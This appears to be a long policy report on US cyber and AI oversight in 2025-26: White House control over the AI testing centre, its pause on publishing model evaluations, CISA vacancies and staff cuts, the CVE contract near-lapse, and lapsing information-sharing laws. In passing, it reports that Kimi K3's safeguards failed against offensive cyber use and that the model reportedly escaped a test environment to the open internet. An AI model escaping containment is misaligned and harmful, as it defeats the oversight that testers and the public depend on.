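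The centre has no independence in law, although the Associated Press also called it an independent division of the Commerce Department and it may have worked with some independence. No statute prevents the secretary from sharing control of it with the White House. An informal arrangement is harder for staff to deal with than a formal one, because if Raman and Cairncross gave different instructions about a report from a developer, staff would have no published order establishing whose to follow.

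Trump has also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. An AI company with a serious problem to disclose may not know whether NIST, Commerce or the White House will make the decisions.

### The halt in publication

The AI centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 2 June Trump signed the order on AI and cybersecurity, directing the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. He did not give this task to the AI centre, which had been testing models for two years.

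A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the report, said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

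One argument for the pause was security. Officials worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker choose which one to use. The order also lets the NSA's director decide when it is appropriate to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. But the security argument is much stronger for withholding technical details than for withholding a summary of whether a model's safeguards work, which customers need before they install it.

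The halt was only partial. In July, NIST published a preliminary assessment by the centre and its British counterpart of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Readers of the assessment already had reason to be careful with Kimi K3 when a researcher reported in August that it had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. The centre also continued to produce guidance, including the October document on incident response.

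The centre appears to have stopped publishing most reports on individual models, with exceptions that officials have not explained. The Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad if taken literally. The centre reportedly stopped publishing results on how far Chinese models repeat propaganda, for example, although the AI Action Plan had directed it to study this and publish as appropriate.

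### Questions from Congress

The first objection on record came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, who were by then reportedly co-managing the centre. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement and asked the White House to let the NSA and the centre work together. He also asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and businesses used the findings, including those on security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

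Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China's ruling party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, requesting answers by 1 September. Khanna (2026) asked the department to justify the changes of director, the removal of the web page and the block on publishing assessments. He also asked how Commerce would prevent incidents like the Kimi K3 escape, how it would measure the risks of Chinese models without a permanent director at the centre, and whether the centre would keep testing those models for propaganda.

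No answer to Khanna is on public record. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that Commerce had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). She set a deadline of 6 November. Her letter concerned her own requests, so it does not show whether Commerce answered Khanna.

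The White House has been similarly reluctant and did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office also declined to hand over key documents on the government's voluntary framework for testing AI models, despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

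Khanna and Lofgren were in the minority in 2026 and had no power to compel an answer when they wrote. A committee chair, who comes from the majority, can usually issue a subpoena or call a hearing.

### Independence against influence

Critics of White House direction fear that the administration could politicise judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

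There is evidence that officials decided which test results the public could see. No public evidence shows that anyone at the White House has altered a result, but outsiders cannot check for alterations in reports they never receive. A developer that disagrees with the centre might also appeal to the White House officials who now help to run it. That possibility could make testers more cautious, even if no company makes such an appeal.

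Others argue that a small unit inside NIST needs powerful backers. The June order supports this view, since the White House gave classified testing to three larger bodies and left the centre out. Leaders who report to Kratsios and Cairncross might hear about such plans earlier and have a chance to change them, and might get other agencies to cooperate more quickly in an emergency.

Supporters of closeness to the White House also expect it to bring money, and there is some sign of this. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said private companies pay testing experts far more than the government does, and he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill to put the centre into law would provide $20 million a year. Its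 sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would require. Lofgren said she would have supported it.

But the pressure for a larger budget came from Congress, where both parties supported the bill. The centre's budget had not changed by November, about seven months after Lutnick reportedly invited the White House to share control, and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 would cut NIST's budget. So far the White House has gained control over publication without any increase in the centre's funding. The budget process is slow, however, so it is too early to rule out that closer ties to the White House will bring the centre more money.

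The plan for tours of duty also makes stable leadership more important. If testers stay only two or three years, a permanent director or long-serving career managers would have to keep track of the centre's promises to developers.

### Research on vacancies and appointed managers

*Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2023), by the political scientists Christopher Piper and David Lewis, found that federal executives tended to give lower performance ratings to agencies with vacancies in Senate-confirmed posts.

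The ratings are opinions, though, and executives who resent a vacancy at the top may judge the whole agency more harshly. An agency's troubles may also contribute to the vacancy, because they make it harder to attract a good nominee. CISA lost its permanent director, a third of its workforce and the president's goodwill at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of its later trouble came from the vacancy.

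In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), Lewis compared federal programmes run by politically appointed bureau chiefs with those run by career officials. He used scores from the White House budget office, which under George W. Bush graded hundreds of programmes from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results. The appointees' programmes scored lower on average, even after he allowed for other differences between them.

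The managers' backgrounds help explain the gap. Career managers had worked longer in their bureaus and stayed longer in their posts, and both were associated with higher scores. Appointees had more education and more management experience in companies or non-profits, but neither was associated with higher scores. These averages cannot predict how LoSapio would perform, but they suggest that experience at Palantir is a weak substitute for knowing the agency.

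The study is a limited guide to incident response. The budget office is part of the White House, and its graders gave credit for qualities such as clear targets and good planning, which are different from being able to reach a vendor outside working hours. Presidents may also send appointees to programmes that are already in difficulty. The data are about twenty years old and predate CISA.

An acting head is often a career official with the experience that Lewis found useful, so the two studies could seem to conflict. Wales fitted that description in 2020, but Gottumukkala and Andersen did not, since both joined CISA in 2025. The agency has therefore had the uncertainty of a vacancy without the experienced insider in charge who usually offsets it.

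Watch officers can still answer calls when CISA has no permanent director. The vacancy matters more when several victims want help and CISA has too few teams, because the law lets the director decide whether to assist. An acting official has held that authority since January 2025.

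## Contracts, boards and laws that can lapse

Even with a confirmed director and a full staff, CISA would depend on outsiders' work and on legal arrangements that can end. MITRE runs the numbering system for software flaws under a contract. Until 2025 another non-profit used federal money to pass warnings to state and local governments, and a board of officials and outside experts investigated major attacks. An exemption from open-meeting rules let companies advise officials in private, and a temporary law protected companies that shared data.

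Each of these contracts, boards and laws needed either renewal or the homeland security secretary's continued consent in 2025. CISA renewed the MITRE contract just in time, so users saw no interruption. The temporary law expired, and Congress revived it. Federal money for the state and local centre stopped and has not resumed.

| Arrangement | Basis | Interruption | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
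| CVE programme | CISA contract with MITRE | None; renewed hours before expiry in April 2025 | Running under a renegotiated contract |
| State and local information-sharing centre | Federal cooperative agreement | Money cut in March 2025, agreement ended that September | Operating without the agreement |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Members dismissed in January 2025 | No public sign of new members |
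| Private advisory meetings with industry | Secretary's exemption | Ended in March 2025 | Successor still in preparation in September 2026 |
| 2015 information-sharing law | Statute with an expiry date | October to November 2025, and a few days in early 2026 | In force until 11 December 2026 |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Statute that needs a detailed rule | Never began; rule due in October 2025 | Awaiting White House review in November 2026 |

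### A day's warning about the CVE programme

When someone finds a software flaw, an authorised organisation, often the maker of the product, gives it a CVE number and publishes a short record. *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* counts 453 of these organisations in spring 2025. MITRE keeps the central list and runs the systems the organisations use. Scanning tools, security advisories and patching systems rely on CVE numbers. An engineer at a water company can use one to check whether the flaw in a CISA warning is the one a vendor fixed last week.

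On Tuesday 15 April 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, warned the programme's board that the contract would run out the next day. *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025) reports that he expected a break in service to harm national vulnerability databases, security tools and incident response operations. MITRE said it would leave existing records online but add no new ones after 16 April. Some organisations held reserves of unused vulnerability numbers, but two companies dealing with the same new flaw would have had no shared entry to consult.

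CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. It used an option, an extra period already written into the contract. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* values the contract at $57.8 million, with options running to March 2026.

The people involved have explained the near miss differently. Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said there had been no funding issue, only "a contract administration issue" that the agency resolved in time. Barsoum said that by Wednesday morning CISA had "identified incremental funding" for the programme (Virginia Business, 2025). Pete Allor, a member of the programme's board, later said the programme used to compete with other projects for whatever was left in CISA's budget. These accounts are compatible if the agency had enough money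 but had not yet committed it to this contract.

Users had good reason to take MITRE's warning seriously, because CISA was cancelling other contracts that spring and paying its own staff to resign. DHS officials did not immediately answer KrebsOnSecurity's questions, so for most of Tuesday MITRE's was the only detailed public account.

### Why users built substitutes for a service that never stopped

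By the time CISA confirmed the extension, alternatives were appearing. Members of the CVE programme's board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the work. Virginia Business reported that they had been planning the move for a year, so the scare only prompted them to announce it. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*.

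Other organisations prepared more quietly. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, developed its own system for identifying vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep issuing them if the central system faltered, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

These preparations made sense even for people who expected CISA to renew the contract again, because building a numbering system and persuading others to use it takes months, and MITRE had given one day's notice of a possible lapse. The extension also set a new deadline 11 months away, which gave users a reason to prepare and some time to do it.

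A substitute with its own numbering system makes users less dependent on Washington, but it also makes flaws harder to track. CVE numbers are useful because everyone uses the same number for the same flaw. If a European database and an American one give a flaw different names, an analyst has to match them before knowing whether two reports concern the same problem, and may miss the connection under pressure. VulnCheck's precaution avoided this difficulty because it used ordinary CVE numbers.

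CISA responded in September 2025 with two documents on the programme's future that appeared to assert its control, according to The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*. Nick Andersen, who ran the agency's cybersecurity work before he became acting director, wrote in the title of a blog post that the programme's future "belongs to CISA". In the post, *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, he called the programme a critical framework that CISA had sponsored for more than a decade. CISA's long sponsorship is a real qualification, but the complaint in April had been about its reliability as the sponsor.

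### The contract after March 2026

The feared repeat did not happen. At a meeting on 21 January 2026, members of the programme's board raised reports of a funding cliff in March and were told that there was none and that planning extended well beyond that month. The minutes from the CVE Board (2026) also record that a member asked again to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and the programme's secretariat again said it could not provide it.

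By March CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's sources said the programme appeared to have moved from a discretionary item to a protected line in CISA's budget. Allor, who understood the change the same way, called it huge. The CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans, and Allor questioned the point of fighting over the programme if he could work with it.

The strength of this protection is hard to judge. It appears to be CISA's own budgeting decision, which a later director could presumably reverse. The contract's value and end date are not public, so companies could again learn of a problem only the day before the deadline. MITRE cited legal protections when it declined to release the contract, and CISA had not answered a Freedom of Information Act request for it. The board has 24 members, including people from Microsoft, Broadcom and Red Hat, but its role is mainly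 advisory.

European governments and companies therefore kept reducing their dependence, partly by taking a larger role inside the programme. ENISA became a "root", a body that supervises a group of numbering organisations. Bada (2026) reported in *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* that ENISA was supervising twenty organisations in August 2026, eight of which it had taken over from MITRE. The newest were NATO's communications agency and AISLE, a company specialising in AI. These organisations issue ordinary CVE numbers, so the arrangement spreads supervision without creating a second set of names.

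The scare of April 2025 lasted about a day, but it could lead to a more serious split. According to CSO Online, people in Europe have discussed amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, to refer to an identifier managed by ENISA instead of CVE. Manufacturers selling in Europe would then have a legal reason to use the European system first.

The CVE programme was working normally in the second half of 2026. In August its board discussed a trial arrangement for researchers who use the most advanced AI models to find flaws, and planned an autumn workshop, according to minutes from the CVE Board (2026). Such discoveries have increased use of the service. By mid-September it had published more than 67,000 new records that year, about 260 a day. A week's interruption would now leave close to 2,000 flaws without a published entry.

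That month CISA released a plan to improve the quality of the records. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Starks (2026) reported that Chris Butera, the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, promised it would keep leading and sustaining the programme, as it had "for more than 25 years without fail". The 25 years include the work of CISA's predecessors, since the agency was created in 2018, and "without fail" is accurate only because of the late-night extension.

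Specialists supported the plan's aims but doubted parts of it. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, said it would not fix the programme's biggest problem, which is that many new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected product. Without one, a company cannot automatically check a new record against its list of installed software. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said CISA could already measure many of the things it proposed to track but did not share the results.

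The programme also depends on particular people at CISA. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's vulnerability response work and sat on the CVE board, was due to start another job in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). In the same month, O'Flaherty (2026) recalled in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that many experts had criticised the programme as a single point of failure.

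Some members of Congress wanted to write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that a proposal for the annual defence bill was a response to the contracting failure of 2025. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA officials saw value in a firmer legal foundation but warned against rules that would stop the programme adapting. Board members had raised similar concerns in January about an earlier draft from a congressional committee. As far as they knew, nobody had consulted the people who run the programme.

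### Federal money for the state and local centre

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, collects reports of cyberattacks on state, local, tribal and territorial governments and warns other governments about them. For two decades, federal support let governments join for free. A county with one computer specialist could receive alerts and ask for help from people who had seen the same attack elsewhere.

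In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year from MS-ISAC and its sister centre for election offices. The non-profit that ran both partly funded the remaining services itself. CISA then let the whole cooperative agreement end on 30 September, and MS-ISAC began charging for membership. Federal support has been gone for more than a year, and neither side has announced a plan to restore it.

CISA replaced the agreement with grants, free tools and direct help from its own staff, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). A reasonable argument for this change is that states can spend a grant on what they need most. The administration also wanted states to take more responsibility for their own preparedness, and a federal agency has little reason to pay an intermediary for services it can provide itself.

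The replacement was least dependable when members first needed it. CISA was promising more direct help after losing about two-fifths of its field advisers. The legal authority for its main cyber grant programme for state and local governments expired on the same day as the agreement, and Congress did not revive it until November.

Small governments probably felt the change most. In a 2024 survey cited by StateScoop, 80% of local government respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A large state can pay a membership fee or hire its own analysts, but a small town may do neither. If it leaves MS-ISAC, the other members no longer hear about attacks on it.

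MS-ISAC was still active in September 2026, when the Center for Internet Security announced a trial with OpenAI. Participating governments were to use OpenAI's technology to find flaws, decide which to fix first and help with repairs. The tools may save time for overstretched staff, but they do not restore the federal support that let every town join for free.

### The board that investigated major attacks

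President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021. Its federal officials and private experts studied serious incidents after the response was over. In a 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. CISA supplied the board's staff, but the board could still criticise a large supplier that incident responders work with every day.

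On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, DHS ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had recently begun an inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that breached American telephone companies. DHS said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources, and invited the dismissed members to reapply.

The board's inquiry stopped while officials were still trying to establish how far the intruders had got. A new administration can fairly want its own advisers, and some critics had objected that private members worked for companies with an interest in the board's findings. But DHS could have replaced the members one by one or let them finish the inquiry first.

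Nearly two years later, there was no public sign that DHS had appointed new members or finished the report. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies have investigated Salt Typhoon, and CISA has published technical advice about it with foreign partners. These efforts can help telephone companies find the intruders, but they are a poor replacement for a public account of why the companies' defences failed and which officials missed the signs.

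This loss is the easiest to overlook because it didn't shut down any service that a victim might call. But a responder who encounters the same technique in 2027 will have less to learn from, and other companies may repeat mistakes that the inquiry would have described.

### Private meetings with industry

A 1972 US law requires groups that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings and normally open them to the public. Public meetings are a problem when the subject is how an attacker could shut down a regional power supply. In 2006 DHS used an exemption in its founding statute to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where representatives of banks, utilities and other operators could jointly advise officials in private.

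Kristi Noem ended CIPAC in March 2025. Industry's own councils continued, and any company could still speak to CISA alone. But when several companies wanted to agree on advice with officials in the room, their lawyers could no longer rely on the exemption that had covered such meetings, so some of the meetings stopped.

DHS planned to replace CIPAC with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience (ANCHOR). Geller reported that CISA was still setting it up in September 2026, 18 months after CIPAC ended. Officials may have had good reasons to reform CIPAC, whose many committees had grown over nearly two decades, but they could have kept it in place until the replacement was ready.

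Money does not explain this gap, because such a council's members are mostly volunteers or officials already on the payroll. A secretary can also create one without Congress. Yet the interruption had lasted more than ten times as long as the autumn 2025 shutdown. It affected planning more than emergency calls, but responders benefit when companies and agencies have already agreed who will do what.

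In February 2026, large operators including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure without waiting for ANCHOR. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, linked the alliance to some operators' loss of faith in the government's willingness and ability to help. Its main goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis.

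Such an alliance can get the largest companies to practise together and exchange contacts. It cannot guarantee that federal agencies will follow its plans, or give its members access to classified intelligence. A small water company also gains little unless the founders choose to include it. ANCHOR could still bring in the federal government if DHS completes it, but operators may be less willing to put their best people into a second organisation now that they have their own.

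### The 2015 information-sharing law

The 2015 information-sharing law lets companies tell one another and the government about signs of an attack, such as the internet address an intruder used, and ways to stop it. It protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. Congress set the law to expire after ten years, so extending it would require a vote in 2025.

Members of both parties and most of the industry supported renewing the law's protection for companies that share technical data about attacks. The renewal stalled largely because Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, wanted to add limits on CISA's involvement in online speech. His demand stemmed from the older dispute over misinformation.

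The law has since had four expiry dates in less than 15 months:

- It first expired at the end of 30 September 2025. The act that ended the shutdown on 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026.
- It lapsed again at the end of January. A spending law signed on 3 February restored it until 30 September.
- In September, before that date arrived, Congress moved the expiry to 11 December 2026.

*Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Congress made the latest extension in a stopgap funding bill. Trump approved it on 2 September, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Of the three extensions, only this one took effect before the law had lapsed.

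Tying the law to spending bills is convenient for Congress, because lawmakers have to pass those bills anyway. But the law and CISA's funding now run out on the same day. If Congress misses the December deadline, CISA will send staff home just as companies lose a legal protection for sharing data with those who remain, as happened in October 2025. Separate deadlines would make it less likely that both lapse together.

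Reviving a lapsed law can protect companies again, but it cannot recover every warning withheld during the lapse. An internet address that identifies an attacker in October may be useless by mid-November. The size of this loss is uncertain because nobody has published a reliable count of the data that companies withheld during the two lapses. Company lawyers have had to review their advice repeatedly. Nine days before the January expiry, members of the CVE board were still sharing informal news of a possible short extension.

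In November, Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. According to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes, the members were considering approaches but had not adopted a rule or a new protection. The existing law was due to expire in four weeks. Industry associations wanted a ten-year extension, but since the law first expired, Congress had not extended it by more than about eight months at a time.

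### The rule that would make reporting compulsory

CIRCIA, the 2022 reporting law, was meant to make CISA less dependent on goodwill by requiring operators to report cyber incidents. That duty will not begin until a CISA rule brings the law into force. CISA missed the deadline for the rule, but this did not interrupt any reporting already required under the law.

Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to complete it. The agency published its proposal in April 2024, a few weeks late, so the final rule was due in October 2025. The administration moved the target to May 2026 and then, after the DHS shutdown, to September. The rule was still unfinished in November 2026, 13 months after it was due.

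Part of the delay had a defensible purpose. CISA estimated that its original proposal would cover more than 300,000 organisations, and companies complained that it was too broad and duplicated other regulators' requirements. A narrower rule might bring CISA fewer trivial reports, which matters when it has fewer analysts to read them. Another few months of drafting could be worthwhile if it produces a rule that companies can follow during an emergency.

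But the delay has also left CISA without information that Congress decided it should have. The agency cannot tell how many serious attacks go unreported, and its analysts can look for patterns only among the companies that chose to come forward. CISA has improved its voluntary form in the meantime, which helps with the reports it does receive. If the 2015 law expires on 11 December, CISA will still depend on most companies to report voluntarily, but those companies will have lost one of the main legal protections that made them willing to share.

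## What the cuts did to incident response services

CISA kept its watch centre, its reporting form and its legal duties through 2025, but had far fewer people to follow up reports. Its own publications allow a rough comparison of what it delivered before and after the cuts. CISA's *2024 Year in Review* covers the last full year before them, mostly by fiscal year. CISA's announcement of its 2025 results, published by HSToday as *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review*, has fewer figures and omits several services that CISA had counted a year earlier. CISA explained that its goals change with the threats and the administration's policies.

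| Service | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, advisories and other products | Almost 1,300 | More than 1,600 |
| Advisories issued jointly with other bodies | 58 | 39 |
| Emergency directives to federal agencies | 2 | 3 |
| Additions to the catalogue of exploited flaws | 185 | 245 |
| Malicious connections blocked on federal networks | 1.26 billion | 2.62 billion |
| Ransomware warnings | 2,131 by November | About 930 from November 2024 to August 2025 |
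| Regional staff's contacts with water systems | More than 3,400 | No comparable figure |
| Incidents triaged by the watch centre | No comparable figure | More than 30,000 |

The largest increase is in blocked connections. CISA runs a filter that stops federal computers from connecting to known malicious internet addresses. The number of blocks can double because attackers are more active, the list of malicious addresses is longer, or one infected machine keeps retrying. The filter needs few people, so the figure shows that it kept working but is weak evidence about the staff who deal with victims.

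### Warnings before a ransomware attack

Ransomware gangs often spend time inside a network before they encrypt or steal its data. Since late 2022, CISA has used that time to warn victims so they can remove the intruders first. It relies on tips about intrusions from intelligence agencies, security firms and companies that run internet infrastructure.

CISA sent more than 2,100 warnings in 2024, up from more than 1,200 in 2023, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The recipients included water systems, hospitals and schools.

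One employee, David Stern, sent all of these warnings. Shortly before the October 2025 shutdown, DHS ordered him to take a job at the Federal Emergency Management Agency in Boston or leave. He contested the order for months and resigned on 19 December. CISA said the programme had not stopped, and one person familiar with it said several employees were preparing to take over. Others doubted that a successor could earn the same trust from the researchers who supplied the tips. One said the private groups that provided much of the information were reconsidering how to deal with CISA.

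The pace of warnings had apparently fallen before Stern left. CISA had sent 3,368 by November 2024, including 2,131 that year, or about 200 a month. In August 2025 Stern put the total at 4,300, which implies about 930 more warnings in nine months, or roughly 100 a month. The two totals may not have been counted in exactly the same way, and the gangs may have been less active or CISA may have received fewer tips. Still, the apparent halving is too large to be the result of rounding, so Stern's departure can't explain the whole decline.

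CISA estimated that the warnings had saved victims more than $9 billion in disruption, response costs and litigation, or about $2 million per warning. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because nobody knows how many of the gangs would have completed their attacks. But a warning costs CISA very little, so the programme could be good value even if it saved only a small fraction of the estimate.

CISA also runs a more automated service that scans the internet-facing systems of organisations that sign up and tells them about flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use. It sent more than 1,700 of these notices in 2023, when the scanning covered nearly 7,000 organisations, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA’s 2023 Year in Review highlights efforts to safeguard critical infrastructure*. By January 2025, CISA was analysing data from 7,791 infrastructure organisations in the scanning service,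 according to *New CISA Report Reveals Improved Cybersecurity Across CI Sector* (Smith, 2025). Scanning can continue after a staff cut, but a small utility may need someone to explain which flaw to fix first.

### Advisers, assessments and exercises

That explanation was part of the field advisers' job. In fiscal 2024 CISA's regional staff recorded more than 9,400 contacts with organisations that attract attackers but have little money for security. More than 3,400 of these were with water systems, twice as many as the year before. A contact could be anything from a full assessment to passing on threat information, so the total only loosely measures how much help the organisations received.

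The number of cybersecurity advisers then fell by about two-fifths. If each remaining adviser had kept the same workload, contacts would have fallen from 3,400 to about 2,000. CISA has not published the actual figure. In July 2025, a source told Axios that many regional employees had left and were unlikely to be replaced, which could weaken incident response (*Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0*, 2025). Almost a year later, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was still asking whether the cuts had weakened regional support (DiMolfetta, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*, 2026).

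Election offices lost the most. CISA carried out more than 700 cyber assessments and nearly 1,300 physical security assessments for them between January 2023 and late 2024, but then halted much of this work. Security Management's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* reports that in November 2025, for the first time in years, the agency did not open the Election Day situation room that had monitored threats across the country. These cuts were a deliberate change of mission, so they are poor evidence of how staff losses affected the services CISA still meant to provide.

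CISA continued to run exercises for cyber and physical emergencies in 2025, leading 148 with more than 10,000 participants. Figures for earlier years are too incomplete to show a trend. The agency ran 200 discussion exercises for election officials alone in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the total was higher before the cuts, but it may have counted smaller events then.

Private firms have begun to fill the gap in assessments. Caitlin Durkovich, a former White House official, and Jeff Greene, a former senior CISA official, started a company that offers services the agency has scaled back. A bank can easily buy such an assessment, but a rural water company that used to get one free will probably go without.

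### Advisories, directives and the catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA published more in 2025 than in 2024, even allowing for the different reporting periods, but its count of joint advisories fell by about a third, from 58 to 39. The true fall may be smaller, because the 2024 count included some joint products other than advisories. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported the figure of 39 from Madhu Gottumukkala's testimony to Congress in January 2026. A joint advisory usually takes more work than a short alert about one product, because the agencies that sign it, often including foreign ones, have to agree on the evidence and the advice.

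CISA could still recognise urgent threats and act on them with most of its staff at home. It continued to issue emergency directives, which require federal civilian agencies to act quickly against a threat, for instance by patching or disconnecting a product. It issued two in 2024 and three in 2025, including one in October 2025, during the shutdown. In February 2026, about two weeks into the DHS funding lapse, it issued an emergency announcement about an attack on Cisco network equipment, and its Canadian and British counterparts issued similar ones.

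Gottumukkala also told Congress that CISA had retired ten emergency directives. Retiring them spares agencies some paperwork, but it is routine administration and little evidence of CISA's capacity to issue new ones.

CISA added 245 flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 185 in 2024 and 187 in 2023, according to Heise's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. CISA lists a flaw when it has evidence that attackers are using it, and federal agencies then have a deadline to fix it. Many companies also use the list to decide what to patch first. SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* reported that the list had 1,484 entries after the 2025 additions, and that ransomware gangs had used 24 of the flaws added that year.

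*Patch, track, repeat*, an annual review by Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco, gives slightly different totals of 186 and 241 and treats the increase as a rise in confirmed attacks. That is probably mostly right, but CISA may also have become better at collecting evidence or caught up with older cases, since 94 of the 2025 additions were flaws numbered in 2024 or earlier. Either way, the team that maintains the list kept pace with more work. It is harder to establish how many exploited flaws the team missed and how long it took to list the others.

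### What people who work with CISA reported

In February 2026, CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* drew on interviews with former officials, lawmakers and people in industry, many of them anonymous. Most said CISA was much weaker than a year earlier, including in its main tasks of coordinating with industry and protecting federal networks.

One person in industry said they used to meet CISA's top officials regularly but could no longer get a reply, while other parts of the government remained responsive. Another said that organisations did not know who was still there to call. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing centre, described fewer briefings and problem-solving calls. He thought CISA still had great value in a national crisis but was unsure it could repeat the role it played in 2024, when an attack on the payment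 company Change Healthcare disrupted hospitals and pharmacies.

Some interviewees partly disagreed. Kate DiEmidio, formerly CISA's director of legislative affairs, said that election security had employed more people than other sectors that needed help, and that the agency had to refocus. She also said its cyber teams had worked evenings and weekends on several incidents in the summer of 2025 and had been "incredible". Greene said CISA was still publishing good reports, though he couldn't tell how their volume compared with the past. Weiss and others saw renewed attention to federal networks, but James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis thought CISA lacked the people for that too.

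Gottumukkala dismissed the complaints as coming from "a small minority who are upset that accountability and reform have come". That description doesn't seem to fit the range of people interviewed. Lewis agreed that CISA needed to change but said it had needed a scalpel and got a sledgehammer. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, called 2025 a tough year for the agency and said many of its best people had left.

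MS-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for state and local governments, lost its federal funding but stayed open, so CyberScoop overstated the loss when it wrote that two such centres had folded. Axios's reporting supports CyberScoop's account of CISA's own contacts. A former senior official told Axios in January that the changes had made it difficult to maintain strong private partnerships (Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026)). By May, Axios reported, former officials and industry leaders were worried that CISA could no longer help utilities and banks prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

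### Prioritisation under Nick Andersen

Nick Andersen has responded to scarce resources by concentrating on fewer things. Security Boulevard's *Revisiting CISA Priorities for FY2026 and Beyond* (2025) reports that in autumn 2025, as the new head of CISA's cybersecurity work, he described protecting federal civilian networks as a core responsibility. In June 2026, when he was acting director, he was preparing a directive telling federal agencies to plan first for the most devastating attacks, according to DiMolfetta's *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* (2026).

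Andersen has applied the same idea to private companies. In November he said that CISA had picked about 100 owners of critical infrastructure for a first round of talks on strengthening their systems. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) describes how it chose them. A government working group listed the companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public safety and defence. CISA compared that list with five to six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value, including where they were already inside networks. Companies that appeared in both came first.

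The talks include assessments of how a company would isolate its essential systems during an attack and recover afterwards. They also extend beyond the 100 to their suppliers. Andersen gave the example of a port, which depends on energy and telecommunications companies. He said the conversations had been productive.

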